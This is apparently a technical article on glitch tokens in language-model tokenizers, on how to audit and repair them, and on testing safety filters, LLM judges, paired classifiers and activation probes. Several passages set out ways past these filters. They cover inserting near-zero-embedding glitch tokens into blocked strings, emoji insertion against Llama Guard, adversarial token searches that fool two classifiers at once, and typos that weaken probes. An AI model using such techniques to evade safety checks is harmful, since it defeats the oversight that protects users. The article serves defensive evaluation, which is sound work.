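In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked text-davinci-003 about "TheNitrome", and it described curry. They then added a space after "The", a change that wouldn't affect how a person reads the question. With the space, the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome", and the model correctly described Nitrome, a game studio.

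A single document can add a glitch token to a vocabulary. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for programming, published the text used to train its tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its glitch tokens to their sources. Several long ones came from a single file that repeated dummy Latin text to illustrate long variable names. Others came from a list of word-game solutions in Swiss German dialects. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any one document can add to the count of a token pair.

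### The audit in three steps

**The auditor looks for entries that ordinary text can't produce.** They turn each token number into text, tokenize that text and check whether the same number comes back. Suppose a developer adds "gs" as token 10 to the nine-token vocabulary from the string-search example, but adds no joining rule for it. The tokenizer still turns "gs" into "g" and "s" (tokens 2 and 4), so no text ever produces token 10.

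Land and Bartolo call such entries unreachable. Many come from configuration errors. Cohere's Command R models had more than 1,400 unreachable entries, all manually added emoji. Users can't reach these entries if a service accepts only text, but they can if they're able to send token numbers. The auditor also sets aside tokens that hold only part of a character, because a test prompt can't contain them as text, and lists reserved tokens separately.

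**The auditor ranks the remaining entries by their embeddings.** Most of the models in the study have one table of embeddings for reading tokens and another for predicting them. Training on a text changes only the rows in the first table for tokens that appear in that text. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks all the values slightly at every step. The row of a token that never appears therefore shrinks towards zero, or keeps its small starting values if there is no weight decay. The auditor calculates each row's length (the square root of the sum of its squared values) and lists the shortest rows first.

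Other models use one table for both jobs. Every training step then adjusts every row, because the model also learns which tokens not to predict, and this pushes all the unused tokens in a similar direction. The auditor averages the rows of some tokens that are known to be unused, such as placeholders, and measures how far each other row points away from that average:

cosine distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

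Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the two rows value by value and adding up the results. Suppose rows had only two values and the average unused row was (3, 4), with length 5. A token with the row (4, 3) would have a distance of 1 − 24/25, or 0.04, and go near the top of the list. A token with the row (−4, 3) would have a distance of 1 − 0/25, or 1, and look normal.

**Asking the model to repeat the suspected tokens can confirm which are glitch tokens.** Land and Bartolo took the top 2% of the list and put each entry into several prompts that make a model almost certain to repeat a normal token. They confirmed an entry only if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt.

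Running the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible entries in OLMo's vocabulary, as a check on the shortcut, confirmed 191 glitch tokens. More than 90% of them were in the top 2% of entries ranked by the embedding signals. Because OLMo's training data is public, the signals could also be compared with how often each token appeared in training, and the two correlated closely.

By this strict standard, glitch tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary. Llama 3 8B had 556. Gemma 2B had 3,161 and Gemma 7B only 800, although the two models share a 256,000-entry vocabulary.

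The embeddings of commercial models are secret, so Land and Bartolo took candidate tokens from open models with the same tokenizer or chose them by examining the tokenizer alone. They tested only whether the commercial models could repeat the strings. All OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the strings. Some also caused trouble in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which probably have a different tokenizer.

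Operators have to adapt this procedure to audit a filter. The first two steps work on any model with a downloadable embedding table, but a classifier that returns only a label can't repeat a string. One substitute is to put each suspect token into a set of harmless sentences and compare the scores with those for the same sentences containing an ordinary rare name. If the token moves the score much more than the names do, it is worth investigating. This extension of the procedure is reasonable but untested.

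Land and Bartolo also tested only BPE models. They expect Unigram may give quite different results, since it doesn't leave the same fragments in the vocabulary. Many filters use Unigram or WordPiece, so the percentages above may not apply to them.

### Other ways to search

Testing every entry takes a long time when a vocabulary has 100,000 or more. Li and colleagues noticed that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in the embedding table. Their tool, GlitchHunter, links tokens to their neighbours, forms clusters, and repeatedly narrows down the suspicious-looking ones. It needed 73.40% fewer queries than testing everything. Its precision (the share of flagged tokens that were glitch tokens) reached 99.44%, but its recall (the share of all glitch tokens it found) averaged only 63.20%. An operator could trust what it flags but should expect it to miss more than a third of the glitch tokens.

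Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *GlitchProber* that glitch tokens produce unusual values in a model's attention, the part that relates tokens to each other, and in other internal calculations. In Llama 2 the differences were largest in the later layers. GlitchProber tests a small sample of tokens by asking the model to repeat them, records these internal values, and trains a simple classifier to predict which of the remaining tokens are faulty. It reached an average F1 score of 0.86 on five open models and took about 40% less time than earlier tools. Unlike a ranking of embeddings, it requires running the model on every token and reading its internal values.

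GlitchMiner (Wu and colleagues, 2026) searches for glitch tokens using gradients, which measure how the model's output would change if an embedding changed slightly. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classifies both GlitchMiner and Land and Bartolo's work as methods that define a glitch token as one the model fails to repeat.

Ranking the embeddings is the most practical choice for a first audit. It takes little computation, Land and Bartolo have published a tool for it, and they checked the tool's ranking against real training data. Other tools' scores are hard to compare with its results because the researchers did not all define "glitch token" the same way.

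### Why the counts differ so much

Llama 2 7B has 32,000 vocabulary entries. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 glitch tokens among them, while Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425 in the chat version of the model, about a fifth of the vocabulary. Both teams asked the model to repeat tokens.

Most of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Zhang and colleagues tested every entry with a single prompt and counted anything but the exact token as a failure. A model that repeats a word without its leading space could fail this test even though it recognized the word. Land and Bartolo often saw such answers and varied their prompts to allow for them. They also tested only the most suspicious 2% of entries and counted an entry only if the model failed almost completely.

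Li and colleagues had added two tests to repetition, and Tang and colleagues used all three to count glitch tokens. A model had to repeat each token, spell it one character at a time and count its characters. If it made a mistake on any test, the token counted as a glitch token. By this definition, glitch tokens made up 17.17% of the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B and 11.86% of that of Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model. The table shows how the total grows as each test is added.

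| Model | Failed to repeat | Failed to repeat or spell | Failed any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,579 (12.9%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10,049 (7.8%) | 13,488 (10.5%) | 15,878 (12.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 (6.8%) | 23,706 (9.5%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 3,058 (9.6%) | 4,400 (13.8%) | 6,240 (19.5%) |

A model that has learned a token's meaning can still misspell it or miscount its letters, as the counting experiments showed. The two extra tests therefore flag well-learned tokens as well as badly learned ones.

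The two Llama models share a vocabulary. The larger model had 14% fewer repetition failures than the smaller one, but 56% fewer tokens that failed only the length test (2,390 against 5,447). This suggests that many length failures reflect a small model's weak counting rather than a fault in the token.

Tang and colleagues disagree. They argue that the failures must have something to do with particular tokens, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the length test. They may be right, but a token can be hard to count just because it is long, so failing only the length test is a weak reason to treat a token as faulty in an audit.

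Even the first column is far above Land and Bartolo's count of 556 for the closely related Llama 3 8B, so these figures do not show that a sixth of Llama's vocabulary behaves like " SolidGoldMagikarp".

Broadly defined glitch tokens are also uncommon in everyday text. They appeared in 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks, but in 7.6% of the programming problems, which contain more odd identifiers. Tang and colleagues' repair changed the input for 489 of these questions, which corrected five wrong answers and introduced two new errors.

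The tokens matter more when a task depends on them. The researchers asked five models to answer questions about things whose names contained a glitch token, copy sentences containing one, and complete code that used one as an identifier. The models failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. Some of those failures would happen with any rare name, so the figure overstates the effect of the glitch tokens themselves.

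### The reported cases in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues cite weak evidence for their claim that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. For GPT-6, they cite a user's bug report whose title describes an endless loop of repeated tokens. Models can fall into such loops for many reasons, so a loop alone doesn't show that a vocabulary entry is faulty.

A forum post about Claude Opus 5, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes a short prompt of ordinary words that introduces further text but ends before providing it. According to the post, the model often writes the missing text instead of asking for it, as a model without instruction tuning would, and then attributes that text to the user. A second account, *What Claude Saw Below*, also describes an unfinished prompt.

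The model evidently understands the words in the announcement, because changing them changes what it writes. One reader who tried to reproduce the behaviour saw it about 70% of the time, while another failed more than 30 times on Claude's website and then succeeded through the API. Punctuation also seemed to matter, so tokenization may play some part, but nobody in the discussion identified a badly learned token. One reader suggested that the model confuses its own role with the user's, which fits the description better than a badly learned token does.

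The measured evidence about current models therefore comes from open ones such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4.

### Deleting the rule that builds the token

An operator who finds a glitch token could try to stop the tokenizer from producing it. In BPE, this means deleting the joining rule that builds it. Suppose token 7, hug, were a glitch token in the nine-token vocabulary. Deleting the rule that joins h and ug would stop the tokenizer from producing it. But the tokenizer also builds "hugs" and "␣hug" from hug, so it would lose those tokens too.

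Tang and colleagues found the same problem in real vocabularies. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure", which the model handles well. After they deleted the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer split "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model failed the tests on it.

Across Llama 3.1 8B's whole vocabulary, deleting the rules did more harm than good:

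- It fixed 36.82% of the 22,026 glitch tokens, or about 8,100.
- It broke 9.73% of the 106,230 normal tokens, or about 10,300.

The share of faulty tokens rose from 17.17% to 18.91%, and for Qwen3.8-27B it rose from 11.86% to 12.74%. Deleting more rules to split the glitch tokens into smaller pieces broke even more normal tokens.

### Replacing the token where it occurs

GlitchPatch replaces known glitch tokens in the tokenizer's output with other tokens that spell the same text, leaving the tokenizer itself unchanged. This works because models handle unusual segmentations fairly well, especially if they have learned every token used. In one example, a model misinterpreted "fortawesome", which refers to an icon library, as a game about building forts. Replacing the token corrected the answer.

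Preparing the replacements takes four steps:

1. List the ways to spell the glitch token with tokens that passed all three tests.
2. Rank them with a quick estimate of how reliable each piece and each neighbouring pair is, and keep the best eight.
3. Discard any that fail a basic check, and score the rest on twelve prompts about repetition, spelling and length.
4. Test the winner on four new prompts. If it passes them all, store it in a table of replacements. Otherwise keep the original token.

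The score in the third step rewards repairs and penalizes new errors and extra length:

score = fixed / 12 − 2 × broken / passed before − 0.02 × added tokens / 8

Suppose the original token passes four of the twelve prompts. A replacement with two extra tokens fixes six of the other eight but breaks one of the four that passed. Its score is 6/12 − 2 × 1/4 − 0.02 × 2/8, or −0.005. The program accepts only scores above 0.05, so it rejects the replacement. If the replacement had broken none, it would have scored 0.495.

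On ten models, this fixed an average of 85.10% of the glitch tokens and lowered their average share of the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. The choice of pieces made a big difference. Just undoing the last join of each glitch token, again only where the token occurred, fixed between 38% and 44% of them in three of the models.

Tang and colleagues found no normal token that stopped working, as expected from a program that never replaces normal tokens. A replacement could still affect how the model processes the words around it. In 1,500 test questions about neighbouring words, replacements corrected six answers and made seven wrong, so any such effect is small.

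Other repairs change the model itself. GlitchProber pulls the model's inner values back towards their normal range, GlitchEdit mixes a token's embedding with those of its neighbours, and GlitchCleaner adds a small trained component that switches on for glitch tokens. In Tang and colleagues' tests, GlitchProber fixed 24.63% of the glitch tokens, GlitchEdit 58.39% and GlitchCleaner 70.73%. Zhang and colleagues had reported 50.06% for GlitchProber on other models. Counting only repetition failures doesn't eliminate the difference, so the choice of models or settings may have lowered GlitchProber's result in the later tests. Tang and colleagues developed GlitchCleaner, so their ranking isn't independent, but an operator with access to the model could reasonably test GlitchCleaner too.

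Building the table took less than an hour on average with eight A100 chips, and using it slowed the models by less than 0.1%. The table works with only one tokenizer and one set of weights, so an operator has to rebuild it after any fine-tuning. It also can't repair glitch tokens that have no usable alternative spelling, which made up 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B.

A service that re-encodes its input must do so before it replaces a glitch token with smaller pieces, because re-encoding afterward would turn the pieces back into the glitch token.

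### How much glitch tokens threaten a filter

In *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs*, written for HiddenLayer in May, Yeung (2026) says the impact of glitch tokens is now "often minimal" because the training of modern models removes many of the problems. Older models could fail dramatically, for example by revealing their instructions. Yeung, one of the researchers behind TokenBreak, illustrates this with an attack on GPT-3.5 in a game about attacking and defending prompts.

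Tang and colleagues' safety test suggests the opposite. They put a randomly chosen glitch token into each of 1,000 harmful requests per model and recorded how often the model gave an unsafe answer.

| Model | Unsafe answers, original tokens | Unsafe answers, tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3% | 4.1% |

Each request had the same text in both columns, so the difference comes from the tokens. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the answers and agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100. Errors at that rate make the low figures in the last column uncertain but are too rare to explain the whole drop.

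The two assessments may both be right. Yeung describes the spectacular failures that made glitch tokens famous, while Tang and colleagues measured a weaker effect across thousands of less obvious tokens. Two of their three models also date from 2024 or earlier, though Qwen3.8 is recent. The experiment shows that the target's own safety training failed, but a separate filter in front of the target might have stopped the same requests.

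Yeung does describe one way past a filter. Many of the glitch tokens found today have embeddings of almost zero length, so the target receives almost no input at that position. Inserting such a token into a blocked string would hide the string from a character search but barely affect the target. Yeung gives no success rate. This works much like inserting invisible characters, and an operator can respond similarly, by removing the target's near-zero tokens from a copy of the text and searching that copy as well.

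A classifier could also fail because of glitch tokens in its own vocabulary, but this is an inference. Land and Bartolo mention that glitch tokens might help someone get around guardrails, but they did not test it. The other glitch-token studies described here also did not measure whether a toxicity filter or a prompt-injection detector misses a message because of one. A badly learned embedding feeds meaningless values into the score, which could raise it as easily as lower it. The evasion rates for added letters and spaced-out words are much stronger evidence of danger, so an operator with limited time should deal with those attacks first.

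The copying task gives more direct evidence of a practical problem for judges, because models correctly reproduced only 39.5% of the sentences containing a glitch token. If a judge has to quote the passage it objects to, code should check that the quotation occurs in the message.

It is better to replace a glitch token for the target and log it for the filter than to block every message that contains one, because many of these tokens are ordinary words in languages that the model saw little of. In Llama 2, for example, "Mediabestanden", Dutch for "media files", is a glitch token. A message should go on to further checks only if it contains several glitch tokens or one in a place where nobody would normally write it.

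## Using language models as judges and comparing two classifiers

A message that needs a further check often goes to a language model judge. The judge has learned from far more ordinary text than a small classifier, including misspellings, so it may recognize a broken word that appeared in no safety example. This should make it less vulnerable to the added letters that got up to 79% of previously caught texts past small WordPiece filters.

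Its verdict still depends on tokens, though, and symbols placed inside words have lowered judges' detection rates by breaking familiar tokens apart.

### Reading a score from the judge's output

To write its verdict, a judge gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and picks one. If it writes "safe", the answer looks the same whether that word had a probability of 51% or 99%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, propose a defence that keeps this information. It works in four steps:

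1. A prompt asks the model to grade how malicious a message is on a scale of whole numbers, and includes some graded examples.
2. The program takes the model's raw scores for the number tokens at the first position of its answer and turns them into probabilities.
3. It keeps the most probable fifth of the numbers, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates the average grade.
4. A second prompt asks how harmless the message is. The program reverses that grade and averages it with the first.

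Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 9. For maliciousness, the model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, so the average is 7.4. For harmlessness, it gives 1 a probability of 0.7 and 2 a probability of 0.3, so the average is 1.3. Reversing the harmlessness score gives 9 − 1.3, or 7.7. The final score is the average of the two, (7.4 + 7.7) / 2, or 7.55. The program blocks anything above 4.5, the middle of the scale.

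The main version uses a scale from 0 to 100, which works only if the tokenizer has a single token for each number. Vicuna, an older open model, has single tokens only for the digits 0 to 9, so it needs a shorter scale. An operator should check which numbers are single tokens before using the method with another model.

Zhang and colleagues tested sensitivity to segmentation by inserting emoji into jailbreaks aimed at Llama 3 8B. They describe seven benchmarks but list results for six. They measured the pass guardrail rate, which is the share of jailbreak queries that a guardrail lets through. They compare SelfGrader with Llama Guard, a Meta language model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, and SelfDefend, which asks a language model to point out the harmful part of a request.

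| Guardrail | Let through, original queries | Let through, with emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 70.05% | 90.48% |
| SelfDefend | 43.69% | 43.06% |
| SelfGrader | 2.51% | 2.18% |

Llama Guard already missed most of the original queries, so the 90.48% figure doesn't measure how many got past it because of the emoji. The emoji raised the miss rate by about 20 points on average, and from 47% to 95% on one benchmark. But the share of queries that both passed Llama Guard and drew a harmful answer fell from 9.20% to 6.72%, probably because the target model refused some of the altered queries or failed to understand them.

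SelfGrader's advantage depends on its graded examples and harmlessness prompt as well as on the output probabilities. Without the graded examples, it let through 70.27% of the original queries, about as many as Llama Guard. Without the harmlessness prompt, it blocked 29.26% of harmless messages, compared with 1.91% for the full method. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons on the emoji queries, so it is unclear which part of the method helps block those. An operator who uses only the output probabilities shouldn't expect the same results.

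### Same tokenizer or a different one

By default, SelfGrader uses the target model as its own judge, so the two share a tokenizer. The judge receives any accent or extra space that the target receives, because no normalizer removes it for only one of them. A service that accepts token IDs can pass the same IDs to both, so the judge can evaluate an unusual segmentation that a text-only filter would never receive.

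The drawback is that the judge and the target may fail on the same inputs. A word that splits badly for the target also splits badly for the judge, and if they are the same model, they also share every glitch token. A forged turn marker can disrupt the judge's prompt too, so the operator has to encode the message separately from the template there as well.

A judge with a different tokenizer may keep "offer" whole inside "coffer" when the target's tokenizer doesn't. In theory, it's also harder for an attacker to find one text that misleads both models. But the judge's normalizer may remove a detail that affects the target.

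If an operator uses only one judge, it is safer for that judge to share the target's tokenizer when the service accepts token IDs or when small differences between characters matter. An operator who already has a filter with the target's tokenizer gains more variety by adding a second filter with a different tokenizer. There is little direct evidence for either choice, because a comparison would require two judges that differ only in their tokenizers.

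### Watching for disagreement between two classifiers

If two classifiers seldom fail on the same text, a large gap between their scores is a warning. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this in June with a DeBERTa classifier as the main filter. An automated search added 20 tokens to each of 100 harmful prompts to lower DeBERTa's score. DeBERTa then scored 49 of the prompts below its blocking threshold of 0.5, including two it had already missed without the added tokens.

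Classifiers that the search had not targeted then scored the same 49 texts. The monitor raised an alarm if the gap between the two scores was larger than 95% of the gaps on clean text.

| Second classifier | Texts flagged |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 37 of 49 (75.5%) |
| Text-Moderation, from the same family as DeBERTa | 46 of 49 (93.9%) |
| Both, with an alarm from either | 48 of 49 (98.0%) |

When Leong added 20 random tokens instead, the comparison with Llama Guard flagged only 12.2% of the texts, so the gap is not just a reaction to gibberish. But at this threshold, each comparison also flags about 5% of clean text, and using both raises that to between 5% and 10%. That is a lot of false alarms for two more detections than Text-Moderation made by itself.

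A language model can also serve as the second classifier. With GPT-4o mini in this role, a simpler rule raises an alarm when the model scores a text at 0.5 or more and the main filter scores it lower. This rule flagged 83.7% of the 49 texts and only 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts.

Reasoning models need enough output tokens to reason and then answer. With a limit of 16 output tokens, OpenAI's o3 returned no valid score in 100 attempts, because its hidden reasoning used up the limit. Leong's program at first turned these empty replies into a default score, which hid the failure. At a limit of 46 tokens, o3 gave a valid score for half of the harmless prompts, but it needed 117 tokens to do the same for harmful prompts with added text. An operator who sets the limit using harmless messages may therefore set it too low for the judge to score attacks. The service should treat an empty reply as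 a failed check rather than a verdict.

Checking whether two classifiers disagree can't replace their own verdicts. In a separate test with two language models, both usually recognized the harmful prompts, so the comparison flagged only 1 of 50. This is harmless if the main filter blocks those prompts anyway. But the comparison also doesn't flag a message that both classifiers miss, because their scores agree.

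### Whether tokenization explains the disagreement

Text that was 20 tokens long for DeBERTa was about 35 tokens long for Llama Guard. Leong suggests that this makes it hard to mislead both classifiers. Replacing one DeBERTa token can move several of Llama Guard's token boundaries, so an edit that lowers one classifier's score may raise the other's.

The study did not test this explanation. The ratio comes from 100 random token sequences, not the attack texts, and the two classifiers also differ in size, design and training. Text-Moderation flagged more of the texts than Llama Guard did, although it belongs to DeBERTa's family and probably shares its tokenizer. Across all pairs of classifiers, Leong found no clear advantage to mixing families. Two classifiers can evidently disagree without having different tokenizers.

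This attack adds a string of tokens that the search chose for their effect on the score. Attacks that exploit tokenization directly can instead add a single letter to change how a word splits, and how well disagreement between the two classifiers catches such edits remains untested.

### What an informed attacker changes

An attacker who knows about the second classifier but can't run it has to hope that a text made to get past the first one also gets past the second. This seldom worked. None of 50 texts that got past DeBERTa also got past Llama Guard.

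An attacker who can run both classifiers can search for a text that lowers both scores. After such a search, 6 of 13 prompts that both had flagged got past both. Leong notes that the search combined information from the two models imperfectly, so a better search might succeed more often.

The attacker can also try to avoid the alarm by penalizing any gap between the two classifiers' scores, but this can stall the search. If the second classifier's score stays near 1, every drop in the first score widens the gap, and beyond a certain gap the penalty outweighs the gain. In the main experiment, this happened at a gap of 0.25, so many searches stalled with the first score near 0.75, where the filter still blocks the text. On one pair of classifiers, 14 of 20 attempts ended with the text still blocked, but on another pair only 3 of 10 did. An attacker can also choose a different penalty, so an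 operator shouldn't rely on the search stalling.

Both searches used two versions of the same DeBERTa model, which share a tokenizer. They show that a closely related second classifier gives limited protection once an attacker can run it, but they did not test whether one with a different tokenizer would do better. Keeping the second classifier private is therefore worthwhile either way.

### Classifiers that read the target's internal values

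While the target processes a message, each of its layers produces a list of values for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained on these values. It needs no tokenizer of its own, so there is no mismatch between how the filter and the target split the text.

The probe may not handle altered text as well as the target does. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) made an average of 3.3 small typing changes per message, mostly near the end. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless messages, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 97.4% of malicious messages before the changes and 85.4% after. Llama usually still understood the text. When asked for the capital of "Crance", it answered Paris and pointed out the likely typo.

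The reason seems to be which tokens the probe reads. A typo rotated the internal values at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average, but the effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. A probe that reads only the last token is therefore vulnerable to a typo just before it. The table shows how many percentage points of detection different probes lost.

| What the probe reads | Typing changes near the end | Typos in every second word |
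|---|---|---|
| The last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| All tokens, averaged equally | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, with learned weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| The highest-scoring tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging all the tokens protects against a few typos but does badly when half the words contain one, because the damaged tokens count as much as the others. Using learned weights or the highest-scoring tokens works better for a service that receives both lightly and heavily misspelled text.

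Retraining the last-token probe on messages with typos reduced its loss from 12.0 points to 3.7. A method that used fewer resources reduced the loss to 0.6 points. The program adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message, reads the values at the end of that text with a probe retrained for that position, and removes the text before the target answers.

David and colleagues did not separate the effect of new token boundaries from a typo's other effects. They measured the change in direction using typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so a word doesn't have to break into more pieces to disturb a probe. In the detection tests, some changes may also have split words differently. The probe results come from a single model.

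*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that added text asking the model to classify the message also improved detection of unfamiliar attacks, tested on datasets left out of training. AUC rose by 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma, but only 0.6 for Qwen, which already did well. Asking for the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign".

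Unfamiliar attacks are a much bigger problem for probes than typos. On typo-free messages from seven datasets left out of training, the last-token probe in *Latent Undertow* caught only 38.9% of malicious messages at the 1% false-alarm setting. The added text raised that to 47.2%. Probes may also depend heavily on particular words. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, removing the text that gave away behaviours such as flattery and deliberate underperformance lowered probes' AUC by 8 to 38 points.

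The main advantage of probes is their low running cost, because the target model already computes the values they read. Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes came close to the accuracy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probe they chose for further tests missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while the judge missed 21%.

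They also tried sending only uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to the judge. This gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the judge alone, though the margins of error were wide. It also saves most of the cost of running the judge, but the judge never sees messages that the probe confidently scores as harmless. Operators who use this setup should also send the judge a random sample of those messages, because some may have successfully evaded the probe.

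## Testing a filter and reading the results

An operator can rarely tell from live traffic which attacks got past a filter, so the operator has to test it on texts with known labels. Published percentages are a poor substitute because they come from tests of other filters on other texts.

### Setting up the test

Each test pair consists of a text the filter should catch and an altered version of it. The table shows invented results for 1,000 pairs.

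| | Altered version caught | Altered version missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original caught | 855 | 45 |
| Original missed | 10 | 90 |

The filter caught 900 of the original texts but missed 45 of those after they were altered, so the evasion rate is 45/900, or 5%. Counting every missed altered text would give 13.5%, but that includes texts the filter had already missed in their original form. Comparing only the total caught before and after, 900 and 865, would show a drop of 35 instead of 45, because the filter caught ten altered texts whose originals it had missed.

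The test also needs unaltered harmless texts, including some that resemble attacks. In *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a DeBERTa filter reached an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test texts but flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless texts from public collections that mentioned subjects such as security or system prompts. Training on 419 extra examples of this kind, written for the purpose, reduced false alarms on similar purpose-written texts from 48.1% to 0.1%, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the texts from public collections.

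A defence can overfit to the attacks its developers know, so they should keep some kinds of attack out of development. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, tested a classifier that reads a text and picks one of several options. They wrote a cleaning program using only some of their attacks, and froze it before running the rest. The program cut the success of the known attacks by 72%, but of new planted sentences by only 27%. Training on altered examples worked much better against new planted sentences, lowering their success rate from 33% to 3%. But it only reduced the share of right answers lost to character edits from 25% to 20%.

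High scores on changes like those in the training data are therefore weak evidence. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa filter caught 98.7% of 405 attacks disguised with digits, look-alike letters or zero-width characters, but its training data had included all three kinds. They kept all versions of a text in the same part of the data, so the filter wasn't tested on a new version of a text it had trained on.

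The operator should set the threshold on separate texts before the test, then check whether it still gives the intended false-alarm rate. One of Khan and P's detection methods, set for 5% false alarms, produced 8% to 18% on an unfamiliar set of options and in other languages.

### Checking the target and repeating the test

An altered text counts as a successful evasion only if it still works on the target. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on models that make decisions, counts an edit only if the correct answer stays the same and the model was right before the edit. Of 822 character edits, 603 (73%) passed that review, and the rest would have been invalid test items.

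The operator should then give both versions to the target. For prompt injections, a harmless planted instruction, such as ending the reply with the word "lemon", is enough. Models don't always answer the same way twice, so *JevAdvBench* also compares its success rates with how often decisions change when a model gets an identical input again. If 3% of decisions change without any edit, a 5% change after an edit is much weaker evidence that the edit had an effect.

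Any change to a filter's tokenizer, normalizer or input format calls for a new test. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, removed the field names from the tool results given to PIGuard, a prompt-injection filter. False alarms fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the filter still caught about 74% of the injections. This change improved the results, but it also shows how much they can shift when the model stays the same.

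It helps to store the token numbers for a fixed set of texts that contain accents, emoji and several languages. If an update changes any of these numbers, the operator should rerun the whole test. Even if none change, the new version may treat other texts differently, so this comparison can't replace the test.

### The evasion rate and the overall catch rate

Because the evasion rate leaves out attacks that the filter missed from the start, the operator should combine it with the original catch rate:

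share still caught = share caught before × (1 − evasion rate)

This assumes that an attacker sends a text unaltered if it already gets through. The table applies the formula to the nine filters that Schulz and colleagues tested with added letters.

| Task | Method | Caught before | Evasion rate | Still caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | BPE | 62.2% | 2.09% | 60.9% |
| Prompt injection | WordPiece | 58.8% | 11.90% | 51.8% |
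| Prompt injection | Unigram | 35.6% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Spam | BPE | 98.1% | 4.28% | 93.9% |
| Spam | WordPiece | 99.2% | 78.93% | 20.9% |
| Spam | Unigram | 99.8% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Toxicity | BPE | 78.4% | 25.26% | 58.6% |
| Toxicity | WordPiece | 78.5% | 76.05% | 18.8% |
| Toxicity | Unigram | 87.7% | 0% | 87.7% |

Someone who chose by evasion rate alone would pick Unigram for all three tasks. That is the right choice for spam and toxicity, but the Unigram filter for prompt injection misses 64.4% of attacks before anyone alters them. The WordPiece filter catches far more, even though it has the worst evasion rate of the three.

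Even the last column doesn't show which injection filter is best. Schulz and colleagues took the injections from prompts that players had sent to a hacking game, and some may not have been real attacks. They also tested no harmless texts. A filter can catch more attacks by flagging more of everything, so a fair comparison sets all the filters to the same false-alarm rate.

Liu compared fifteen filters this way, with each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo's tool results. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. Across all fifteen filters, rankings on the two benchmarks were practically unrelated, so the operator's own messages are the best test material.

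### What zero successes can show

The Unigram injection filter caught 356 of the 1,000 original texts, and the added letters got none of those 356 past it. That doesn't prove the true evasion rate is zero. If the rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no success in 356 independent attempts would be (1 − *p*)^356. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/356) = 0.0084, or 0.84%

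If no attempt to get past a filter succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of attempts. With any higher rate, at least one attempt would have succeeded more than 95% of the time. This estimate is called the rule of three, and it has long been used in medicine, where a treatment with no observed complications may still carry a risk.

The formula also gives the number of prompts a planned test needs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 prompts without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. The prompts must be reasonably independent. If the 356 texts were 36 texts in about ten near-identical versions each, the bound would be about 8%.

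The bound of 0.84% applies only to that way of adding letters, on texts like those in the test. As Kaur points out, a measured rate depends on the attack procedure and the scoring rule as well as on the model. Chester's merged words got past a different Unigram filter, and the 0.84% bound does not rule out such an attack.

A failed attack is informative only if it would probably have worked on a weaker filter. Suppose an attack fails against 10% of weak filters and 90% of strong ones. One failure multiplies the odds that the filter is strong by nine (0.9/0.1). If the attack fails equally often against both, a failure is no evidence of the filter's strength. An operator who gets zero successes should therefore run the same attack on a filter known to be vulnerable. If it fails there too, the attack was probably too weak, or the test program has a fault.

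A test result of zero false alarms also needs an upper bound on the false alarm rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reports an upper bound of 0.4% for a detector that flagged none of 825 harmless records. If 2% of the records were attacks, as few as 77% of the detector's alerts could be real at that bound, compared with 100% if the false alarm rate were zero.

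### Random typos and changes chosen against the filter

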